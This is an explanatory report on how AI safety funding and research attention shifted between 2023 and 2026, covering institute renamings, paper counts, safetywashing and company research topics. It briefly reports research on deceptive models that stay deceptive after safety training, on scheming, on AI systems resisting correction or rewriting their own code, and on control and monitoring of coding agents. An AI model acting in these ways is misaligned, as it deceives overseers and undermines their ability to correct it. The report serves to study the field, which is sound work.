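# Did risk framing move AI safety funding and research attention? The evidence, 2023–2026

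## What are framing, risk and attention, and how can each be measured?

Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund research into the harms AI might cause, and their spending has grown fast since 2023. They sort these harms into categories such as misuse, bias, cyber attack and loss of control. A category may gain funding because people learned something new about the danger, because somebody renamed the problem, or because politicians started talking about it.

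A British case shows how hard it is to tell which of these happened. In November 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test new AI models. Its remit ran from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely" (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). On 14 February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that its work "won't change", but in the same press release the government announced a new criminal misuse team and ruled out any focus on "bias or freedom of speech" (UK Government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name better matched what the team had always worked on, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Critics saw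 a pivot from safety to national security (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

The institute's remit included bias in 2023 but not in 2025. If hardly anyone there was working on bias, dropping the word would have changed little about its work. If the work did change, the reason is still unclear, because either new evidence about criminals using AI or the change of government would explain it.

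### Framing

Framing is the choice of which aspect of a problem to stress and what to call it, while the facts stay the same. In the classic account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), someone who frames an issue may define the problem, name its cause, judge those responsible and recommend a remedy. Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The share choosing the certain option was 72%, but it fell to 22% when the researchers described that option as 400 people dying.

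In that experiment, only the wording differed. *Framing Theory* calls this an equivalency frame and contrasts it with an emphasis frame, in which speakers stress different considerations. Arguments over what to call AI risk are nearly always about emphasis, which makes them harder to study because a change in emphasis can also convey new information. For example, a minister who begins to stress crime may also be reporting real news about it.

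Take a chatbot that, given an odd enough prompt, repeats strangers' phone numbers and medical details from its training data.

- **As safety:** the model does something its developers never intended. The remedy is more testing before release and a more robust model.
- **As security:** an attacker has found a way to extract data. The remedy is security standards and a plan for responding to incidents.
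- **As ethics:** people have lost their privacy without agreeing to it, and nobody answers for the loss. The remedy is consent and redress.

All three descriptions are true, and they follow distinctions that researchers make. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but acknowledges that misuse is hard to classify. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts privacy loss and discrimination as ethics issues.

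A funder who swaps one word for another may also end up paying different people who use different methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety field to philosophers worried about human extinction, and notes that researchers in different subfields use "alignment" with different aims. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares, only safety researchers used terms related to catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, while ethics researchers wrote far more about labour conditions and the environment.

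Researchers measure frames by analysing text. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an early example, in which Fast and Horvitz tracked keywords and sentiment in 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI. Word counts are easy to produce, but Entman warned against relying on them. Counting treats every mention as equally influential, and a frame found in a text may have no effect on its readers.

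### Salience

Salience here means how much public and political attention an issue has at a given time. (Entman used the word for something narrower, how noticeable a piece of information is within a text.) Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed that this question mixes two things. In his model, an issue scores for each person roughly as

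importance × problem,

where "importance" is the weight the person gives the issue and "problem" is the distance between what they want and what they have. The issue with the highest score becomes the answer. AI could therefore climb the list because people care more about it, because it is going worse, or merely because inflation fell and left room at the top. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, tried asking for the most important "issue" instead, and got strikingly similar answers. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

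People can worry about AI without treating it as a priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. But in a survey by The Argument, an online magazine, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct and still did not rank AI as important. An issue's rank and its trend can also lead politicians to different conclusions. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in January 2026 but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

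### Risk updates

A risk update is a change in the estimated likelihood or severity of a harm, caused by new evidence. The best way to measure one is to ask the same experts the same question before and after the evidence arrives. Test results can substitute for this because they show when new evidence appeared, such as when a model completes a step in a cyber attack that last year's models failed. But there is no update unless the result changes someone's estimate.

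Officials seldom publish the estimates behind their decisions. A crisis also makes a risk more salient and provides new evidence about it at the same time, so a budget increase the next month could be a response to either.

### A common yardstick for risk categories

A risk category is a group of harms used to organize funding, research or testing. Every funder has its own list of categories, so comparing them requires a common list. The most widely used candidate is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected existing classifications of AI risk and sorted their entries into a single scheme. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

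| Domain | Subdomains | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment of groups, toxic content, unequal performance |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | False information, loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Mass disinformation and surveillance, cyber attacks and weapons, fraud |
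| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Concentrated power, inequality, devalued human work, AI races, weak governance, environmental damage |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare, interacting AI systems |

Some common terms map onto this easily. *Misuse*, harm from people deliberately using AI to cause it, is domain 4. *Misalignment*, an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, is subdomain 7.1. *Structural risk*, which arises from how AI changes competition, power or institutions and has no single culprit or faulty system, falls mostly in domain 6.

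Other risks don't fit the subdomains well. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, and no subdomain has that name. The nearest are 5.2, on people handing decisions to machines, and 7.1. Cyber risk is split between 2.2 (attacks on AI) and 4.2 (attacks using AI). Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (*CBRN*) weapons belong in 4.2, but a test of whether a model could help build one might equally go under "dangerous capabilities" in 7.2.

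The subdomains also differ greatly in size, which can distort a count. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, applied the list to OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. They found that OpenAI had left 21 of the 24 subdomains off its priority list for evaluation. But OpenAI's priorities included biological and chemical weapons and cyber attack, which all fall under subdomain 4.2, along with autonomous weapons and explosives. Its remaining priority, AI self-improvement, was classified under both 6.5 (weak governance) and 7.2. Three out of 24 is a fair measure of how broad OpenAI's priorities were but a poor guide to how much danger they covered, since the repository does not record how likely or severe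 any risk is.

Slattery and colleagues could place only 87% of their entries in a domain, and they have not tested whether outside coders would sort risks the same way. AI welfare appears in 3% of the source documents and risks from interacting AI systems in 7%, but their rarity may only mean that the topics are new. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the list with reports from 18 US state AI committees and found only a partial match. Even so, using one flawed list for every funder is better than using many lists that differ between funders.

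### Four measures of attention

The quantity to track is the *allocation share*, the part of a total that goes to one risk category. The total can be money, papers, tests or staff.

**Money** is the most quoted measure, and people often count promises as spending. A careful count separates *commitments* (money promised) from *disbursements* (money paid out), which can fall in different years. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain had "already invested £100m in a new taskforce", more for AI safety than any other country. The taskforce had spent only about four months building its team, so it had probably paid out little of that sum. It is also unclear whether all of the £100 million should count as safety funding, because UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, described it as previously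 announced money for a taskforce whose initial focus would be public services.

Double counting inflates totals further. If a foundation gives $5 million to an intermediary, which passes it on to laboratories, both will list the $5 million as grants, and adding their lists gives $10 million.

**Papers** are public and easy to count, but researchers choose their own labels, as do grantees when they describe a project to a funder. A group that studies attacks on language models can call its work "safety" in one application and "security" in the next. Giving unchanged work a new category name in this way is *relabelling*. What a term like "AI safety" covers can also change gradually, which is *semantic drift*. Imposing a fixed definition from outside avoids both problems, but the definition can partly determine the findings. *Whose Safety?* uses a rule that assigns most work on social bias in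 language models to ethics, and acknowledges that its finding about where race research falls is therefore "partly true by construction".

**Tests** show what developers and governments check in practice, especially in *pre-deployment evaluation*, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Counts of these tests can miss unpublished work. The U.S. government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) put the center in charge of "unclassified evaluations". A public count will miss any classified ones, which are likely to concern weapons and cyber attack. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also test for more than their frameworks list. Coggins and colleagues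 note that OpenAI checked two of its 2025 models for bias, hallucination and deception, none of which its framework listed as a priority for evaluation.

**Staff** numbers are harder to inflate with an announcement because they count people actually doing the work. But the same person can be counted twice. AISI's criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office, so both could count its staff, and two funders who each pay half a researcher's salary may both report one researcher. Companies rarely publish headcounts by risk.

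### Four explanations for a shift

If the share of money going to work on misuse really has risen, there are several possible explanations. It may reflect a *risk update*, meaning funders saw evidence that misuse was likelier or worse than they had thought. It may reflect a *change of framing*, meaning the risk was described differently although the evidence hadn't changed. The cause may also be *feasibility*, since people tend to work on problems that have become tractable, whether or not those are the worst ones. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until models produced some. Or there may have been a change in *who has money*.

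That last explanation is easy to miss, because shares can move without anybody changing their mind. Imagine a foundation that spends $10 million a year, 80% of it on misalignment, and a government that spends $10 million, 20% of it on misalignment. Together they devote half their money to the topic. If the government's budget triples and both keep their priorities, the share drops to 35%. In general, the overall share $S$ of a category is

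$$S = \sum_f w_f \, s_f$$

where $w_f$ is funder $f$'s part of all the money and $s_f$ is the part of its own budget that the funder gives to the category. A change in who has money works through $w_f$. The other three explanations work mainly through $s_f$, so the first job with any funding dataset is to see which of the two moved.

| Explanation | What one should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
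| Risk update | Published estimates or test results change first, and funders with different vocabularies then move the same way |
| Change of framing | The shift follows a new name or slogan, among bodies that adopted it, with no prior change in risk estimates |
| Change in feasibility | Work grows soon after a new tool, dataset or form of model access appears, even on risks that experts rank low |
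| Change in who has money | The total shifts while each funder's own split stays about the same |

These can operate together. New evidence may persuade a minister to adopt a new slogan, and the slogan may bring in a new funder. Dates matter because the order of events is often the best available clue to what caused what.

### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

Coggins and colleagues are the source for the company frameworks and the Seoul commitments, Migineishvili and colleagues for the American executive orders.

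- **26 October 2023:** Sunak announces a British AI Safety Institute.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on federal oversight of AI.
- **2 November 2023:** Britain launches the institute as the first AI Safety Summit closes at Bletchley Park.
- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, AI developers promise to publish safety frameworks.
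- **January 2025:** The Trump administration begins to dismantle Biden's AI policies.
- **14 February 2025:** Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI publishes the second version of its framework.
- **3 June 2025:** The US Department of Commerce announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- **November 2025:** President Trump signs the "Genesis Mission" order, which lets agencies share federal scientific data with technology companies.
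- **January 2026:** Blue Rose Research finds that AI has gained more importance among Americans in a year than any other issue.
- **October 2026:** A poll finds that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

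## How much of the growth in AI safety research is older work under a new name?

The number of safety papers at ten leading AI conferences rose about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Nobody has measured how much of that increase is relabelled older work. Conference growth explains a small part of the increase. AI ethics kept its share of papers, so renamed ethics research can't explain much either. The main remaining candidates for relabelling are robustness (keeping a model working when its inputs are noisy or hostile) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). Researchers worked on both before 2020, and they still disagree about how much of that work belongs to AI safety.

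### Counting the papers

The 38-fold figure comes from *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing, and the other three, which specialise in ethics and society, supplied only 2.5% of the papers. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research addresses racism against Black people, so they first had to decide which papers counted as safety research.

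Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract. The first pass sorted them into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. When in doubt, the model classed a paper as ethics or safety, because the second pass could only remove papers. This left 8,374 candidates, 3,172 of them in safety. The second pass used a longer prompt to score whether the concern was a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal of each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the side notes, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

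Their narrow definition of safety covers "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control, CBRN weapons and other catastrophic risks. They took it from the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish and from the field's own research agendas. They put work that makes ordinary models more dependable in the reliability class.

| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
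|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The growth in safety papers is the growth of the conferences multiplied by the growth of safety's share:

$$\frac{1282}{34} \approx 38 \approx \underbrace{\frac{20160}{6946}}_{2.9} \times \underbrace{\frac{6.36\%}{0.49\%}}_{13}$$

If safety had kept its 2020 share, the 2025 conferences would have carried about 99 safety papers. For comparison, ethics papers rose 3.8-fold, from 318 to 1,213, mostly because the conferences themselves grew 2.9-fold. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers, and safety overtook it in 2025.

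The 2020 figure is so small that a minor error in it would greatly change the growth multiple. If the model missed a dozen safety papers that year, the true increase would be 28-fold. The later figures are more reliable, and they show that most of the rise is recent. Safety's share tripled between 2020 and 2023, then more than quadrupled in the next two years.

### How far to trust the classification

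Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different company, repeat the work on samples. In the first pass, the two models made the same keep-or-drop decision on 98% of papers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.89. In the second pass they agreed on 85%, but kappa fell to 0.46. Some of that drop is an artefact, because most candidates passed and kappa tends to be lower when one label is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.79.

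One of the two researchers then judged the cases on which the models disagreed. On the first pass, the researcher sided with the main model in only 12 of 30 cases, and all 18 errors were papers that the model should have dropped. On the second pass, the researcher sided with it in 29 of 34 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the data.

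The weaker second pass strongly affects the growth figure. Silva and Oduro report that the candidates' share of all papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. Safety candidates therefore made up 2% or slightly more of all papers in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold rise. The rest of the 13-fold increase comes from the share of candidates that survived the second pass, which rose from at most a quarter in 2020 to roughly four in five in 2025.

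Two explanations fit those numbers. Perhaps the first pass let in a similar number of irrelevant papers each year and the second pass removed them, in which case the 13-fold figure is about right. Or perhaps many researchers in 2020 mentioned safety only in passing, and by 2025 people doing similar work presented it as a main goal. A model that reads only titles and abstracts would count that relabelling as growth. The steady gap fits the first explanation slightly better, since large-scale relabelling should have reduced the number of papers that mention safety only in passing. Reading the hundred or so safety candidates that the second pass rejected in 2020 would do much to show which explanation is right.

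### New work, new topics or new labels

Safety's share can rise in three ways. People can do *new work* that nobody was doing before, established researchers can *switch topic*, or they can carry on as before and *relabel*. Each would leave different traces:

| | Authors' earlier papers | Works they cite | Classification with words like "safety" and "alignment" blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work | Few or none | Mostly recent | Still safety |
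| Switching topic | On other subjects | A break with their earlier papers | Still safety |
| Relabelling | On the same subject, without the safety label | Much the same as before | Often falls back into an older category |

No published study has run these checks, but the dataset in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, comes close. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model then accepted as relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors: 2,874 "pure" safety papers, 2,959 "pure" ethics papers, and 609 that used both vocabularies.

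About 78% of those authors appear on only one paper. Their earlier work may be among the roughly 96,000 papers that the filter removed, so they are not necessarily newcomers. Tracing them through the full collection could separate new entrants from people who had switched topics or relabelled their work.

A mass migration of ethics researchers into safety looks unlikely. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same side. After five steps through the co-author network, a safety researcher could reach only 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled at random. However, 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides, so many could change labels without much effort. The stronger evidence against migration is that ethics never lost share as safety grew.

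Robustness research is a likelier source of relabelled work. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, an attack on an image classifier is reliability research, while an attack on a language model is safety research. A laboratory that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and language models in 2025 would therefore count as having moved into safety, even if its methods and staff had barely changed. If this happened often, reliability's share of papers should have fallen as safety's rose. Silva and Oduro classified every paper, so they could check this, but they did not publish yearly totals for reliability.

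### How the definition changes the count

Silva and Oduro also checked how their model had classified the 4,317 papers that appear in both their dataset and Roytburg and Miller's. Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly, including robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Silva and Oduro: ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
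|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams mostly agree on which papers are about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, Silva and Oduro classify only about 510 that way, even before the second pass removes any. They put nearly a third in general machine learning, including papers that use safety words in another sense, such as "conservative" methods in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error).

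A broad definition makes the field look older and its growth less sudden. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that researchers published about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022. Its total includes work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable models, much of which Silva and Oduro would class as ethics or reliability. By this count the field grew 315% in five years, or about 33% a year, and still made up only 2% of AI research. Silva and Oduro's narrow count more than doubled every year on average. The periods differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but broadly defined safety research was clearly growing fast before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

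An earlier CSET study tried to avoid relying on labels by grouping papers according to which other papers they cite. An author can easily reword an abstract, but it is harder to disguise which literature the work builds on. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used keywords to find 42 promising clusters, then read titles and abstracts to discard those with too little relevant work. The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). They called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and warned that their clusters included some irrelevant papers and missed some relevant ones.

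The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In an early case, a classifier labelled a photo of a school bus an ostrich after researchers changed the photo too slightly for people to notice. The robustness clusters held almost no papers before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017. Silva and Oduro's rules would exclude much of this work because it concerns image models. Citation clusters could in principle show whether today's attacks on chatbots grew out of this work, but CSET's map changes as new papers arrive, and an August 2021 update replaced all eight clusters with merely similar ones.

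*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorts them by the type of risk they address. The largest of the eight groups deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction or rewriting its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of engineering that made aircraft and nuclear plants safer, and that people have only recently narrowed the term to existential risk. If they are right, robustness research could have been called AI safety from the start.

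The paper's search method biases the result somewhat, because it looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" turns up many papers about noisy data. Excluding papers that gave no safety motivation limits this bias. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, just before the steepest part of the rise, so it doesn't show what kind of work drove that part.

### What safety papers are about now

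The mix of topics changed a great deal even under Silva and Oduro's fixed definition. Papers on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% of safety research in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. This group includes alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised AI agents, fell from 18% to under 1%.

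Those 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers. In absolute numbers, interpretability grew from about 19 papers to more than 400, agent foundations went from six to about eight, and hardly any topic shrank. Research on language models was added to the existing work, and grew as companies released chatbots to the public.

This counts against relabelling as the main explanation, at least for the largest block of growth. Few people had a chatbot to attack in 2020, so a 2025 paper on breaking a chatbot's safeguards studies something new even if its methods are old. Interpretability is a harder case. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that "mechanistic interpretability" is a recent term, and that researchers have tried to look inside neural networks since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". Silva and Oduro classify a paper as safety if it offers general insight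 into how models reason, and as reliability if it explains a model's output after the fact. An author's choice of emphasis in the abstract could therefore change how the paper is classified.

Some terms have also changed meaning. "Alignment" originally meant making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. By 2024, common alignment benchmarks measured whether people liked a chatbot's answers, which also depends on how capable the chatbot is. "Scalable oversight" originally meant supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check, but according to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), researchers increasingly used it for methods that improve performance in mathematics.

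### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, use the term *safetywashing* for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. This differs from relabelling robustness research because the older work in safetywashing may have had nothing to do with safety.

To see how easily this could happen, they tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. That score captured 71% of the variation in the test results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical,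 and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, as a measure of alignment | 78.7% |
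| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Group differences in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Bias when a question lacks context | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first five benchmarks were about as close to general ability as ordinary ability tests are. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score improve and advertise it as safer. In a real case described by Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported another version of BBQ as a safety metric, although its creators meant it as an ordinary comprehension test to compare with the bias test. In that version, each question includes all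 the context needed to answer it.

A high correlation undermines the claim that safety research produced the improvement on a benchmark, but the benchmark can still be useful. People benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever made it improve. The exact percentages are for models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

This criticism has since influenced how researchers count papers. Silva and Oduro cite Ren and colleagues as a reason for counting reliability separately from safety, so that general improvements don't inflate the safety total. Roytburg and Miller also cite the criticism but keep their broad definition. Part of the gap between the two counts therefore comes from disagreement about whether making a model work better should count as making it safer.

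### What the growth left out

Few of the conference papers are directly about catastrophe, though public arguments for AI safety often are. Silva and Oduro found 28 such papers out of 2,182 (1.3%): 14 mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, two about control (keeping an AI system in check even if it works against its operators) and one about biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together made up 72% of the papers.

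The usual reply is that researchers publish such work elsewhere. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, journals, workshops and industry reports, although AI companies publish much of their safety research themselves. They also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new tests for dangerous capabilities are likely to appear. For this kind of testing, they cite a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which suggests that their sample misses relevant work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not review online forums such as LessWrong, although they describe them as central to the field.

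Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many later reappear as conference papers, which would count the same work twice. That choice is defensible, but it means that the 1.3% figure describes only conferences and may be far too low for the field. The figure also counts work on catastrophe narrowly. Each paper has one main topic, so a study of how to stop a chatbot from giving weapons advice could be counted among the 422 red-teaming papers or the 124 on safeguards instead.

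Researchers have rarely relabelled work on racism as safety. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Because the definition classifies most work on social bias as ethics, Silva and Oduro also checked which vocabulary researchers used, however a paper was classified. Of 254 papers that focus on race, just three described the harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that safety measures did damage, for example that filters for toxic language treated speakers of African American English unfairly, but still presented this as ethics. If researchers were relabelling whatever they could as safety to gain attention, these papers would have been easy candidates.

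### A new official name for AI

Keyword counts of American government documents now have to account for an unusually clear case of renaming. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that federal agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change the legal definition, and it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) described the result as a terminology challenge for organisations that manage AI.

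The federal change of wording from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" creates two opposite errors for researchers. A search for the old term will appear to show federal interest falling after September 2026, while a search for the new one will appear to show a boom in concern about machines that surpass people, which is what "super intelligence" meant until then. Literature reviews could also miss relevant work, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms, which included "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", would miss a government report that used only "SI". Old grants keep the old wording and new ones may not, so a count of federal grants has to search for both names and then check what each project does.

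## Which safety topics do frontier AI companies publish on?

Between January 2022 and July 2024, five out of every eight safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were about either training models on human feedback or interpretability. The companies published almost nothing on several other topics, such as the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Their combined output of safety papers has grown since, but no later count sorts the papers by the same topics.

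### A baseline for 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and included papers that were on a company's own site or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. They used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the best-fitting category.

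| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, or help people judge answers they can't easily check | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model's internal numbers represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
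| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Look for kinds of AI that are safer than today's from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build flawed models on purpose in order to study the flaw | 1 |
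| Multi-agent safety | Study the risks of AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 |

This definition of safety excludes bias, most privacy research and fixes for products already in use, so the table can't show whether companies neglect those.

The small numbers near the bottom are sensitive to errors and search rules. The first version of the study had 61 papers because a coding error dropped 19 relevant ones, and IAPS still gives the total as 61 on its website. Correcting the error in September 2024 raised one category above zero. The zero for multi-agent safety is also partly due to the search rules. DeepMind researchers helped create Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, but the study excluded work of this kind for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords.

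Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 papers on interpretability, the second-largest topic in the table.

### What became of the nearly empty categories

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They suggested that governments, philanthropists and universities might need to step in.

**Model organisms** take their name from biology, where researchers study mice because experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. In 2024, for example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found only five papers on model organisms among 2,328 safety papers at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. That count is probably too low, because each paper got a single label and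 another 34 were labeled "scheming and deception".

Companies do support this work by mentoring outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, lists model organisms among the topics that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor on. Much of this mentoring happens through MATS, a training programme that led more of the conference papers than any company did. A count of company papers would miss most of that work.

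**Multi-agent safety** did better at the conferences, with 45 papers, but those came from the whole field, not just companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that research on agents was notably absent from company output up to March 2025, despite a boom in products that use agents. In April 2025, DeepMind's safety team published a long research plan that named four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but concentrated on the first two. Harm from interacting systems would mostly count as structural.

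For **safety by design**, the later evidence is more about the field as a whole than about the companies. One strand, agent foundations, accounts for 27 of the 2,328 conference papers, and its best-known proponent, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had moved away from it by 2024. Another strand tries to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below some threshold. Delaney and colleagues noted that a British public research agency had put £59 million into this second strand, so it would get attention whatever the companies did.

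Control also had no papers, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. That forecast seems right so far. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists control as part of DeepMind's safety work, and OpenAI has described how one of its models reads the full records of its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Yet the three conferences accepted only nine control papers in eight years, so paper counts would barely reflect the change.

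### Harms after a model is released

Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition that includes research on products people already use. They added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared all five with six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model then sorted these 1,178 into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy, AI agents, and risks after deployment.

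Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Counted this way, companies wrote 255 safety papers and universities wrote 438, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers, about a sixth compared with about an eighth for universities.

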